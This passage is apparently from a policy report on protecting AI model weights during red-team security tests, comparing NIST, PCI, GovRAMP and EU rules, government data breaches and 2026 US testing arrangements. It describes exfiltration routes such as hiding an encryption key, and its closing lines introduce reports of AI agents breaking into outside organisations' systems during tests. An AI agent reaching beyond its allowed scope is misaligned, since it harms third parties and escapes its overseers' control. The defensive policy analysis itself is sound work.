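| NIST | Whatever the test plan allows | Encrypted storage, apart from the everyday network | The testers | When nobody needs it any more | The tested organisation, in some cases |
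| European Commission | Whatever the approved test plan allows | Secure storage, with no details | The testers | At the end of testing | A regulator, before the control group hires the testers |
| GovRAMP | Passwords from deceptive emails, during the test only | Left to the rules of engagement | Left to the rules of engagement | Captured passwords after testing | Reviewers, who see only the report |
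| PCI Security Standards Council | Enough to prove the flaw | Card data under PCI DSS's own rules | The organisation removes accounts; nobody in particular removes tools | Left to the rules of engagement | Nobody in particular |

### What testers may copy

The clearest limit comes from the card industry's PCI Security Standards Council, which wants testers to do no more than demonstrate a flaw. Under one definition it accepts, a test succeeds when the tester can see restricted data without meeting the expected barriers. Testers who come across card data should tell the organisation immediately and record exactly what they saw and how they reached it. The organisation should then investigate at once and, if necessary, respond as it would to a real break-in. Anthropic's bug bounty terms contain no such emergency step for model weights.

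If a test could expose personal details, NIST suggests using invented data on a separate system. It also warns that separate systems usually differ from the real ones, so testers may miss weaknesses. A developer that builds a copy of its systems without the weights faces the same problem.

GovRAMP requires testers to send deceptive emails to the staff who run a cloud service. The emails lead to a page that captures user names and passwords. Testers must destroy the passwords afterwards, and they report employees' roles and the number deceived, but no names. Another test checks whether staff will run an untrusted script. A record that the script ran is enough, so testers don't need to capture a password. The second test is a better example to follow for model weights, because testers don't capture sensitive data that they must later destroy.

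The EU regulation leaves the limits to a test plan that both the control group and a regulator approve. Its broad definition of sensitive information includes intellectual property and anything an attacker could readily use against the company. A developer's weights and a report on how to reach them would both fit that definition.

### Where testers keep it

NIST's guide makes testers responsible for storing their findings securely, because in the wrong hands the findings "would provide a blueprint and roadmap" for an attack. It recommends encrypting them, keeping them off the everyday network and protecting them with a different login from the computer's. In hotel rooms, testers should put the laptop in the safe or attach it with a cable lock. These measures may be adequate for notes on an ordinary company, but they would be far too weak for a copy of a frontier model.

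Tests are often more realistic when the testers work from outside the organisation. But NIST warns that outside premises usually offer less control over who can access the machines, and that a stranger who watches the traffic could learn about the organisation's weaknesses. Testers who rent a server should wipe and rebuild it before the test to remove anyone else's software. Wiping it afterwards is harder because the testers can't access the physical disk.

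### Who undoes the changes

NIST expects testers to remove any tools they install on a client's machines and any files those tools create. The client should give each tester a separate administrator account, so that it can monitor what each person does and close the accounts at the end. NIST's template for rules of engagement has a place to state whether testers may install, create or change files, and what must happen to those files later. GovRAMP tells testers to follow this template, although one passage in its guide cites the wrong appendix.

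The PCI Security Standards Council asks testers to list everything they changed. The tested organisation should then remove the accounts created for the test, including any that the testers created. The Council also says that the testers' tools "should be removed at the end of the testing", but not who should remove them, so each side could easily assume that the other will do it.

The EU regulation has the most detailed list of clean-up steps. Testers must shut down the servers that control their tools, remove back doors and other malicious software, securely delete captured passwords and keys, and tell the company which accounts they compromised. They must also plan for backups. If the company backs up a server while a tester's program is on it, restoring that backup after the clean-up would put the program back.

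A tester's list of changes may leave out those that the organisation made itself. GovRAMP has companies let the testers' internet addresses and email domains through their firewalls and filters, and its guide sets no date for withdrawing the permission. The PCI Security Standards Council likewise advises companies to stop their protective software from interfering with a test. If the permission is still in place when a testing firm gives up a rented address, the company's firewalls will also let through the next customer to rent it. An AI developer should therefore keep its own list of exceptions and combine it with the testers' list.

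### Who checks, and whether testers comply

NIST describes organisations that end testers' access to all test data once the final report is submitted. In those cases, a qualified person from the tested organisation should check that the testers wiped their copies. For other tests, the guide leaves the wiping requirements to the organisation's policy or the test plan.

Under the EU regulation, most of the checking comes before the test. Before hiring a testing firm, the control group must show the regulator that the firm meets the requirements, including those on clean-up. It must also keep the firm's documents on qualifications, insurance and references. That duty does not cover clean-up, so it would not create a record of whether the testers removed their back doors. Before the test, the control group must also consider the risk that testers will not fully restore systems.

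All these rules are good evidence of what regulators and industry bodies expect, but weak evidence of what testers do. For example, a GovRAMP reviewer can see whether a report contains passwords, but not whether the testers still have them on a laptop.

The best-known figures on compliance with testing rules don't measure clean-up. The PCI Security Standards Council's press release *PCI Council Publishes Guidance on Penetration Testing* (2015) cites a Verizon report from the same year, which found that security testing was the only area of PCI DSS where compliance fell over the previous year. The finding is old and concerns testing as a whole, but it shows that companies can fall behind on testing rules even when the rules are mandatory. Inspectors accepted the repairs at the Interior Department on the information they had and later found them incomplete, which is a further reason to doubt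 written assurances.

An auditor could directly measure how often clean-up fails by choosing finished tests at random and searching for leftover tools and data. The sample would have to be fairly large, because even if the auditor examined 30 tests and found nothing, the true failure rate could still plausibly be almost 10%.

### Keeping records and destroying them

Destroying all the records on the last day of a test would best protect them from thieves. But according to NIST, a retest can confirm a repair only if it exactly repeats the original test, which is difficult without detailed notes.

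The EU regulation also has testers and defenders replay the attack together so that the defenders can learn from it. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks and the replay can come up to 10 weeks later, so testers may have to keep notes from the first day for 22 weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that testers dispose of data at the end of testing. A sensible reading is that testers delete the tools and captured passwords when the attack phase ends but keep their notes until the replay.

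Auditors may want records kept for longer. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS, as reproduced by Securitm, requires companies to keep the results of tests and repairs for at least 12 months. BreachLock, a security-testing company, describes the same rule in the current version, 4.0.1. A company that tested every year, as GovRAMP normally requires, and kept its results for a year would always have at least one report that a thief could find.

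Testers may also need records to defend themselves. NIST recommends logging every command and keystroke, partly because an organisation may blame testers for damage they did not cause. The log also helps defenders tell the testers apart from a real attacker. If someone stole a developer's weights a month after a test, investigators would probably suspect the testers first, and a complete log could help clear them.

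The rules partly resolve this conflict by treating different kinds of record differently. A report can say that testers captured an administrator's password without including the password. GovRAMP bans readable passwords from the final report, even in encrypted form, and requires testers to mask other sensitive data so that readers can't recover it. A European regulator can ask for reports without sensitive information. Masking doesn't help with the attack route, though, because a report without the route is of little use to the people who have to close it.

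NIST and the PCI Security Standards Council mostly leave the other dates to the organisation and its testers. A developer could set them according to who still needs each record. The dates in this schedule are illustrative.

| Record | Who still needs it | When it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Captured passwords and keys | Nobody, once the developer knows which accounts to fix | The day the attack phase ends |
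| Screenshots and captured files | Testers writing the report | When the developer accepts the report |
| Detailed attack route | Testers and defenders | When a retest confirms the repair |
| Log of commands | Both sides, in case of a dispute | When the time limit for legal claims has passed |
| Summary of flaws and repairs | Auditors | After at least a year |

It is harder to decide who should keep the command log than who should keep the other records. The log contains the attack route, so the developer will not want the testers to keep it. But if only the developer has the log, the testers must trust the developer not to alter it in a dispute. The testers could keep a hash of the log, which reveals nothing about the route. If the developer later produced a log with a different hash, the testers could show that someone had changed it. A hash would not help if the developer destroyed the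 log, so a cautious testing firm might ask for a third party to hold an encrypted copy, with the key split so that neither the developer nor the testers can open it alone.

### Overwriting, destroying and erasing the key

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's pointer to it and leaves the data on the disk. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a draft that NIST finalised two months later, describes three more thorough methods. Clearing a device protects against recovery with ordinary tools. Purging it prevents recovery even in an advanced laboratory and may leave the device usable. Destroying it also prevents such recovery but makes the device unusable.

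The usual way to clear a disk is to overwrite it with harmless data. At 500 megabytes a second, one pass over a terabyte takes about 33 minutes. Some organisations used to overwrite disks many times, in extreme cases 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because the extra passes add very little protection.

Overwriting works poorly on flash storage, which most modern laptops use, because the drive keeps spare space that the user can't reach. In the draft's example, the user can reach only 900 GB of a 1,024 GB drive, and the other 124 GB may still hold old data. The most compact useful part of a trillion-parameter model in the earlier worked example is almost the same size, at 125 GB. In practice the hidden space would probably hold scattered fragments, and a thief would need specialised equipment to read them, though a state could afford it. Many drives have a built-in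 command that wipes the hidden space too, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer made it work properly.

Physically damaging a storage device does not always destroy the data on it. Modern devices store data so densely that even a small fragment can hold a lot of it, so Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data. They mention shooting a hole through a drive as an emergency measure, but this leaves other parts of the drive readable. Melting and burning remain options. Customers of a cloud company can use none of these methods, because they have no access to the physical disks and share them with other customers.

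For cloud storage, erasing the encryption key may be the only way to purge data. The testers encrypt everything before they store it, and later erase the key. Erasing the key leaves only unreadable data and can take a fraction of a second, however large the file. This works only if the encryption is strong, the data was never on the device in readable form, and nobody has another copy of the key. Key backups are a common problem, because a company can use them to recover the data. The final version of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) adds advice on when it may be acceptable to rely on keys managed outside the device.

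Erasing the key reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a dishonest tester could copy the key first. A typical strong key is 32 bytes long and fits on a slip of paper as 64 letters and digits, so a tester who had an encrypted copy of the weights would need to hide only that slip. The developer can reduce this danger by keeping the key in a device that uses it without revealing it. But the tester can still copy any data that their computer displays or processes in readable form.

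### Why a certificate can't rule out another copy

After wiping a device, an organisation can issue a certificate. Chandramouli and Hibbard say it should include the device's serial number, the method and software used, how someone verified the result, and that person's name and signature. They separate checking that the wiping process finished without errors from deciding whether the process was good enough for the data in question. For example, an overwrite of a flash drive could finish without errors and still be inadequate for the data it held.

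If an organisation has not tracked its devices from the start, its certificates show only that it wiped the devices they name. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that such records can't show whether it wiped all its devices. Nobody will notice a missing certificate for a laptop that was never on the organisation's device list.

Even complete tracking would not show whether another copy exists, because copying a file does not change the original. To prove that no copy existed, an inspector would have to search every device anyone could have used, including unknown ones. A certificate is still useful because it makes a named person responsible for a specific claim, and a false claim could support a lawsuit. Compensation would not bring back stolen weights, although the EU regulation requires outside testers to carry insurance against misconduct and negligence.

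A log of every copy is stronger evidence than a certificate alone. For each copy, the log would record the file, its hash, its location, who was responsible for it and when that person deleted it. The basic log that NIST recommends includes the time, tester, machines, tool, command and comments, but has no separate entry for where the output went. A copy log reveals copies left behind by mistake, such as a forgotten folder of screenshots, but not copies that a dishonest tester chose not to record.

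The developer can check the log against its own measurements of outgoing traffic. Suppose 3.2 GB left the network for the testers' servers and the log accounts for 3.0 GB. The missing 200 MB is 0.02% of a one-terabyte model, so the testers can't have sent the model out by that route. But 200 MB is enough for every report and screenshot from the test, so measuring traffic is much better at ruling out a stolen model than a stolen report. It also misses anything carried out on a drive, as Trenchant's exploits were.

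### Draft rules for a test aimed at weights

A developer could put these six rules in its agreement with a red team:

1. Real weights never leave the developer's systems.
2. Testers prove access with a calculation on the server that holds the weights.
3. Every tool stops working on a date that the control group sets.
4. The developer replaces every credential that the testers captured or used.
5. The control group runs its own search for leftovers.
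6. Reports and other test records stay in the developer's custody.

The ban on taking weights out builds on the PCI Security Standards Council's advice to do no more than prove a flaw, and on the rule against downloading data in Anthropic's bug bounty. A ban that names weights explicitly and allows no exceptions appears to be new. It makes tests somewhat less realistic, but using a dummy file of the same size restores most of the realism.

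In proof by calculation, testers show that they reached the file by returning hashes of blocks that the control group picks. The nearest precedent is GovRAMP, which accepts evidence that a script ran as a substitute for a captured password. None of the four texts describes a challenge of this kind, so the rule is mostly new. A thief would read the whole file, which might set off an alarm that the 50 small reads for the hashes would not. The control group can test that alarm separately by having a program read the entire file on the server and discard the data as it goes.

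The EU regulation requires expiry dates as part of its "scope and date kill switches". A date switch stops a tool after a certain day, and a scope switch stops it from running on machines outside the test. A date switch may fail if the machine's clock is wrong, so the tool could also shut itself down after a week without contact from the testers. Either of these would disable a program restored from an old backup. A simple web shell may have no room for such a switch, and the control group could refuse to allow the shell. These switches make the test considerably less realistic if the red team is imitating a state, since a patient attacker may leave a program dormant for months. The control group could permit a later date on a few named machines and put those machines at the top of its clean-up list.

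GovRAMP already says that companies should require password changes after each test, and the EU regulation requires testers to report the accounts they compromised. The draft rule extends this to the keys that programs use, such as those that let an automated job load a model. Replacing these keys does not make the test less realistic, since it happens after the attack, but it can interrupt the developer's work. It also complicates the retest. To check a repair late in the attack route, the developer may have to give the testers new credentials equivalent to the ones they captured.

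The clean-up search has precedents in NIST's advice that someone from the tested organisation should check the wiping and in the PCI Security Standards Council's list of changes. The new step is that the control group searches before reading the testers' list, so it can estimate how many changes both sides missed. Suppose the testers list 40 changes, and the control group independently finds 34, of which 32 are on the list. The search caught 80% of the listed changes. If it was equally good at catching unlisted changes, the two it found suggest there were about 2.5 in total. On average, half a change would remain unfound, so another search would be worthwhile.

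This estimate will be too low if the tools that testers tend to forget are also the hardest to find. The comparison is still useful as a warning. At the federal agency CISA tested, defenders found one kind of control program and missed six others, so if their search had found nothing, that would have been weak evidence that nothing was there. The search doesn't make the test less realistic if it starts after the attack phase. The control group can also ask the defenders for help then, since it no longer has to hide the test from them.

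The draft rule would keep records in the developer's custody by having testers write their notes and report on the developer's machines from the first day. This goes further than the practice NIST describes, in which some organisations end testers' access after the final report. The machines should be separate from the developer's everyday network, or a thief who broke into that network could find the report.

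The servers that control the attack are harder to take custody of. NIST notes that an independent internet connection makes it harder for defenders to trace a test to its source, and defenders might recognise servers that belong to their own company. The developer could have a third party rent the servers and hold the encryption keys itself, so that it could make the stored data unreadable when the test ends. This would make the test somewhat less realistic, because the testers couldn't use the servers and working methods they know best. One more company would also know about the test.

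Sole custody also makes it easier for a developer to hide a bad result. To prevent that, an outside auditor could read the full report on the developer's premises and take away only a version that omits the attack route.

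## What breaches of government bodies show about official testers

A government agency is an obvious choice to check a developer's test records, and some proposals would have it run the test too. Its staff may know things about foreign hackers that no testing firm can find out. But a thief could then look for the results on the agency's computers as well, and the agency may have other uses for the results.

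### The case for government-led testing

Gekker and colleagues write that a developer can generally buy a test that imitates criminals (OC3) and some state hacking services (OC4), though often at a high price. No commercial service can fully imitate the most capable states (OC5). A government team could come closer because it can draw on intelligence about how those states break into networks, whereas a private team knows mainly about break-ins that it has investigated or that others have chosen to describe.

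*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes an OC3 group as about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million. An ordinary state operation (OC4) has about 100 people and up to $10 million for roughly a year. A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states (OC5) could have 1,000 people, several years and close to $1 billion.

No government is likely to spend $1 billion on testing one company, so an official team would need shortcuts. For tests at this level, Gekker and colleagues would give the team insiders' credentials, entry to buildings and full knowledge of how the systems work. They would also give it the network access an attacker could gain from a previously unknown software flaw. Testers could deploy malware, deceive staff and use real or simulated human sources. By the end, they would hold much more complete information about the company than an ordinary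 red team does.

The same paper calls for rules on handling sensitive findings but does not write them. It suggests using assessors with security clearances, handling data strictly, and disclosing results in tiers, so that some readers see more than others. It also argues that a company's wish to protect its secrets should not limit what assessors may examine. The paper separately warns that a system for sharing threat information could increase risk instead of reducing it if the system were breached. A government store of test reports would have the same problem.

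The commercial interest of the three authors from Irregular explains this proposal less well than it explains some of the others, because the proposal would move work from private firms to officials. Irregular could still benefit, since the paper also allows for tests that officials support but don't run.

Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned with tampering, such as an attacker secretly training a model to write insecure code. They would split the testing between two groups because few people are expert in both parts. Intelligence agencies' teams would try to break into the stores of training data, the computing clusters and the systems used to develop models. Private specialists would then try to corrupt a model, working on a separate copy of the training system so that a mistake could not ruin a real model.

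The intelligence teams would therefore attack real infrastructure, and a team that controls a computing cluster may well be able to read the weights on it. The proposal does not limit what the team may copy. Testing would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in the second year. By the third year, the government could require participation from developers that hold large federal contracts or that it has designated as critical infrastructure.

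Banerjee and Aarne cite Eligible Receiver 97, a classified American exercise in 1997, as a precedent. A red team from the National Security Agency simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. Using only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment, it showed that the defences were inadequate. The findings helped lead to what later became US Cyber Command.

The exercise provides little evidence about the value of secret intelligence, because the NSA team used only public tools. A skilled private team might have found the same weaknesses. The exercise is better evidence that an official test can push institutions to act on unwelcome findings.

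Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results to keep them from becoming a guide for attackers, and share anonymised lessons with the other companies. Classification limits who may read a report, but not where it is stored, how long the agency keeps it or what else the agency may do with it. With only one or two companies in the pilot, the others could easily guess where an anonymised lesson came from.

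### What official bodies have lost

The best-known breaches of government bodies involved material similar to a red team's report on an AI developer, including companies' descriptions of their own weaknesses, regulators' confidential emails and working attack tools. None of them involved such a report itself.

| Body | What it held | Length of exposure | What the public evidence confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
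| CISA | Chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses | Four days in January 2024 | An intrusion, with no evidence that data left |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Staff emails about the banks it supervises | About 20 months, according to Bloomberg | Access to highly sensitive emails |
| NSA | Hacking tools | Unknown before the first publication in August 2016 | Theft of the tools, which the thieves published |
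| CIA | Hacking tools and their documentation | About a year before the agency noticed | Theft of at least 180 GB, by an internal estimate |

CISA, which tests other organisations' defences, also ran an online system where chemical plants reported the dangerous substances they held, their vulnerabilities and their security plans. In a June 2024 notice, CISA said that someone had broken in through a remote-access device between 23 and 26 January, installed a web shell and used it several times over two days.

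CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data. This is more reassuring than Facebook's similar statement about Instagram, because CISA had encrypted the files and said the intruder did not have access to the keys. But CISA could not rule out that the intruder had seen plants' security plans, or personal details that companies had submitted so the government could check staff for links to terrorism. The affected companies and people learned of this about five months after the break-in.

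The chemical programme's legal authority had expired in July 2023, after Congress failed to renew it. Six months later, CISA was still holding plans it no longer had the power to require. It may have expected Congress to revive the programme, but an intruder could have benefited from its keeping the plans either way.

The OCC, which supervises national banks in the United States, had a longer and worse breach. In February 2025 it found that an administrator's account was interacting with staff mailboxes in unusual ways. In April it told Congress that the intruders had reached highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had been reading the emails of about 100 officials since mid-2023 and had access to some 150,000 messages.

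JPMorgan Chase and BNY then cut back the information they sent the OCC electronically because they were worried about their own security, according to Bloomberg. Banks have to give their supervisor the information it needs, so they could only change how they shared it. A developer in a voluntary test, however, could withdraw. One breach might then end the whole programme, even for agencies that had protected their records well.

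The intelligence agencies lost tools that were ready to use. From August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, and the public still does not know how it got them. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, and 28 days later criminals used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

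A CIA employee copied the agency's hacking tools in 2016, and the agency learned of the theft when WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017. An internal report later that year estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Staff shared administrator passwords with one another, and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The investigators wrote that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state without publishing it, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

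Even the low estimate exceeds 125 GB, which might be enough to hold a compact version of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier worked example. The high estimate equals 34 full copies of that model. An insider at a highly secret agency could therefore remove a model's worth of data unnoticed, though an agency storing a frontier model today might protect it much better than the CIA protected its tools in 2016.

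These cases show that neither a security mission nor secrecy is enough to keep records safe. They don't show that governments are worse custodians than testing firms, because the public record probably includes a larger share of official losses. US agencies must tell Congress about major breaches, while a private firm that loses a test report may have to tell only its client. Thieves also target private testers, as FireEye's experience shows.

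### When the tester has other uses for a flaw

An agency that protects its records perfectly may still use them in ways the developer would not accept. The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. If its testers found an unknown flaw in software that an AI developer uses, the agency might also be able to use that flaw to spy on a foreign government that runs the same software. Telling the software's maker would protect the developer, but the agency would eventually lose its access to the foreign network.

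The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret, and published the current rules in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw that isn't yet public submits it to a board with members from agencies including the NSA, the CIA and the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and State. The board considers how many people use the product, how easily others might find and exploit the flaw, how useful the flaw is for intelligence or policing, and how secrecy would affect companies and allies.

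If the members cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that loses the vote can appeal. When the government decides to disclose a flaw, it aims to tell the maker within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw secret, the board reviews that decision every year. The government can also take a middle course, such as telling selected organisations how to protect themselves without explaining the flaw.

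An unclassified summary for the 2023 financial year reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through this process. Ten of them came from earlier years, so the yearly reviews do sometimes change a decision. The summary did not give the number of flaws the government kept, so outsiders cannot tell whether it normally discloses them.

Keeping a software flaw secret is risky because someone may steal it. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a Windows flaw, for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that the tool had been stolen. If a test uncovered a similar flaw at an AI developer, the developer could remain exposed for years while the government used the flaw elsewhere.

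The process would not apply to most of what a red team finds, because the rules exclude poorly configured systems. Many attack routes depend on poor configuration, such as an account with too many permissions or a password left on a shared drive. No board would have to decide whether the agency may keep a record of these weaknesses. Under the rules, agreements with private companies can also restrict disclosure, so the contract for a test is important. It could require testers to report every flaw to the developer on the day they find it and leave the developer free to inform the software's maker.

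### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Developers also have to consider how officials might use the findings against them. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. After Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

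Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The dispute was still unresolved in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that officials used the results of a security test in this dispute, but they could in a future one. A confidential report showing that a red team had reached a company's weights would strongly support calling that company a security risk, even if the company had volunteered for the test.

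A separate episode in June shows how quickly a finding can have consequences. The government used export-control law to force an Anthropic model off the market, apparently after Amazon reported a way around the model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the decision as arbitrary because officials had not based it on formal tests or agreed thresholds. The article is commentary, and officials may have had unpublished reasons. But a developer would reasonably ask what the government might do with a report on that developer's security.

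The NSA has kept working with Anthropic despite the Pentagon's designation. Defense One quotes the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying "We want access to all the models". According to New York Times reporting cited in the same article, the NSA is using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks. It is also evaluating how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

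The NSA is thus both a user of the developers' models and a possible tester of their security. This gives it good reason to want the weights protected from foreign thieves, but also a reason to want more access than a security test requires. Anthropic and other developers could separate the two roles with a contract that bars the officials who test their security from negotiating over the use of their models.

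### What the 2026 arrangements cover

The main US arrangement for testing frontier models measures what the models can do, not how well developers protect them. It began with the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed officials to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

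Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order calls for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which officials would define with developers in a framework. It rules out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence.

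The government finished the framework at the start of August. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) describes tests of models' hacking abilities and notes that the White House official did not immediately explain how the government would report the results. Companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the text, and Conner found it still unpublished in mid-October (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

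Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. During the 30 days, the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log access in detail. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

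These precautions are sensible, but they leave open where the weights would be. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service or running a version inside a government system. Officials could measure most hacking abilities through the company's service, without holding the weights. If they instead ran the model on government machines, each review could put a copy of an unreleased frontier model outside the developer's control for up to a month. That could expose the weights even if the programme never tests the developer's security.

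Developers have few ways to check the government's judgement. The threshold for covered models is classified, and officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The government can justify keeping the exact tests secret, since a list of hacking tasks that worry the NSA might help an attacker. It has less reason to hide its rules on storage, access and deletion, because publishing them would reveal little to a thief and would let outsiders judge whether the government is a safe custodian.

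The public may also be getting less information about product tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. The *CAISI Letter* from the Office of Senator Budd (June 2026) raised reports that the centre had been directed to stop publishing its findings. Earlier agreements that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, made with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

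A second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), comes closer to testing developers' own security. Signed on 5 June, it gave defence, energy and intelligence officials until 3 October to develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure advanced AI technologies. The partnerships may include "joint AI red-team exercises", help with vetting staff, shared intelligence about threats and better security for data centres.

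The phrase "AI red-team exercises" could refer to attacks on a company's network or to attempts to make its models misbehave. The first reading is plausible because the same sentence mentions vetting and data centres. But the memorandum only permits such exercises, and sets no rules on what testers may copy, who keeps the findings or when anyone must delete them. It provides for a classified annex, which might contain such rules.

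Developers may also worry that the memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may make exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", so a company could lose its other government work and still have officials testing its systems.

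### Keeping less in government hands

A developer and an agency could reduce the risks of theft and unwelcome use by limiting what the agency keeps after the test, though no single measure addresses every risk.

| Measure | Protection if someone breaks into the agency | Protection against other official uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept at the developer | Strong | Partial, since testers remember the route | The developer controls the evidence |
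| Inspection on site | Strong only if notes also stay on site | Partial | Inspectors may grow too close to the company |
| Split custody | Strong while the file stays locked | Strong while the file stays locked | Anyone who opens the file can copy it |
| Fixed deletion dates | None before the date | None before the date | Hard to prove that no copy remains |
| Reports without working exploits | Partial | Weak against an agency that can rebuild them | Harder for others to check the finding |

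The simplest measure is to have official testers write everything on the developer's machines, as the draft rules in the previous section would require of private testers. A thief who broke into the agency would then find only what officials had written elsewhere. Many agencies would find this measure inconvenient because their analysts could not compare findings from several companies at their own desks. That comparison is one of the main benefits of an official programme, but a central collection of several developers' weaknesses would also be the programme's most valuable target.

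Gekker and colleagues suggest the nuclear industry as a model for continuous assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. Inspectors based permanently at an AI developer could follow repairs from week to week without carrying detailed notes back and forth. But they might come to identify with the company, so the agency would need to rotate them.

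The OCC breach shows the limits of this measure, because the OCC already places examiners inside the largest banks and sensitive bank information still ended up in its email system. If inspectors at an AI developer emailed headquarters a weekly summary, someone who broke into the agency's email could learn almost as much as from the full file. The rule has to cover emails, drafts and meeting notes as well as the final report.

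With split custody, the agency can store the report but cannot open it alone. The testers encrypt the report and divide the key into three shares, one each for the developer, the agency and an independent third party, such as a court. Any two shares can recover the key. A thief who broke into the agency would get the encrypted report and one share, which is not enough to decrypt it.

The method works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 20. Someone picks a random slope, say 7, and draws the line that starts at height 20. The three shares are the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 27, 34 and 41. Someone who holds only the first share cannot work out where the line started, because the slope could be anything. Two people who combine the first and third shares can see that the line rises by 14 over two steps, so the slope is 7 and the key is 20. Real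 systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

This arrangement also deals with disputes, because if the developer refused to open the report, the agency could ask the court to contribute its share. The arrangement is stronger than CISA's protection for the chemical plants' files, because CISA held both the data and the keys. But it protects the report only while it is locked. Officials who have opened the report can photograph the screen, and the people who carried out the attack already know the route.

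Fixed deletion dates would have helped most in the chemical case. If CISA had deleted the plans when its authority expired, the intruder would have found much less in January 2024. Fixed dates would have helped far less at the OCC, because deletion limits the damage from a short break-in but does little about a long one. Deleting every email after 90 days would have removed old messages, but an intruder who stayed for 20 months could have read each new one as it arrived.

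Federal law also limits the deletion dates that US agencies can promise. Agencies must keep official records until a schedule approved by the National Archives allows them to destroy the records. Before the test, the developer and the agency would have to settle which documents count as official records and which schedule applies. Otherwise, the agency could sign a contract to delete a report in six months and then find that the law required it to keep the report for years.

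Leaving working exploits out of a tester's report would reduce the damage from a leak. The Shadow Brokers' release was harmful partly because criminals could use EternalBlue with little modification. A report that identifies an account with too many permissions, but omits the code to exploit it, is much less useful to an unskilled thief. A capable state could probably write the missing code itself, so this measure protects best against attackers a developer should already be able to stop.

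With these measures combined, the agency would hold very little that a breach could expose. Official testers would work at the developer's site, leave their exploits and notes there, and take away only a locked copy of the report, with a deletion date agreed in advance. The developer would still have to trust the testers not to reveal what they learned, as it would with a private firm.

### Holding a developer to account without the file

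The main objection to these limits is that a tester who keeps nothing cannot hold the developer to account. Suppose an agency finds in March that an attacker could reach the weights with one engineer's stolen password. It leaves every record with the developer and comes back in September. The developer now says the problem was minor and that it has been fixed. Two of the six testers have changed jobs, and the others remember the details differently. The agency has no record it can use to dispute the developer's account.

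The Interior Department's inspectors provide some evidence for this objection. They found that old repairs were incomplete partly because they still knew what they had recommended in 2015. An agency that had destroyed all its records might have tested something else and missed the incomplete repairs.

One reply is that accountability requires much less than the full report. The agency could keep a single page listing the number of flaws and, for each one, its severity, the promised repair date and the retest result. It could also keep a hash of the full report, so that it could detect any changes to the developer's copy. A thief who stole the page would learn that a company had three urgent problems in March, but not where they were. That information could still embarrass the company or encourage an attacker, so the page would need protection.

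A retest also gives the agency evidence that does not depend on the developer's honesty. If the testers can repeat the attack, the repair has failed. The short record shows the agency what to check, but the testers need the original route to repeat the attack. They could read it at the developer's office or, if the developer had lost or altered its copy, in the locked file.

These replies assume that the agency can insist on a retest. Under a voluntary arrangement the developer can refuse one, and the agency's single page would then show only that nobody had checked a promise. Banerjee and Aarne's plan would give the government more leverage, because a developer that wanted large federal contracts might eventually have to take part. After Anthropic's experience, developers may see that leverage as the main danger. They would have less to fear if the contract let the agency use the findings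 to demand repairs but barred it from using them in any other dispute.

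## Incident reports: security tests in which AI agents reached outside systems

Human testers decide whether to stop at a boundary, and a contract can penalise them if they don't. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed tests in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems without anyone intending it. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person approving each one.

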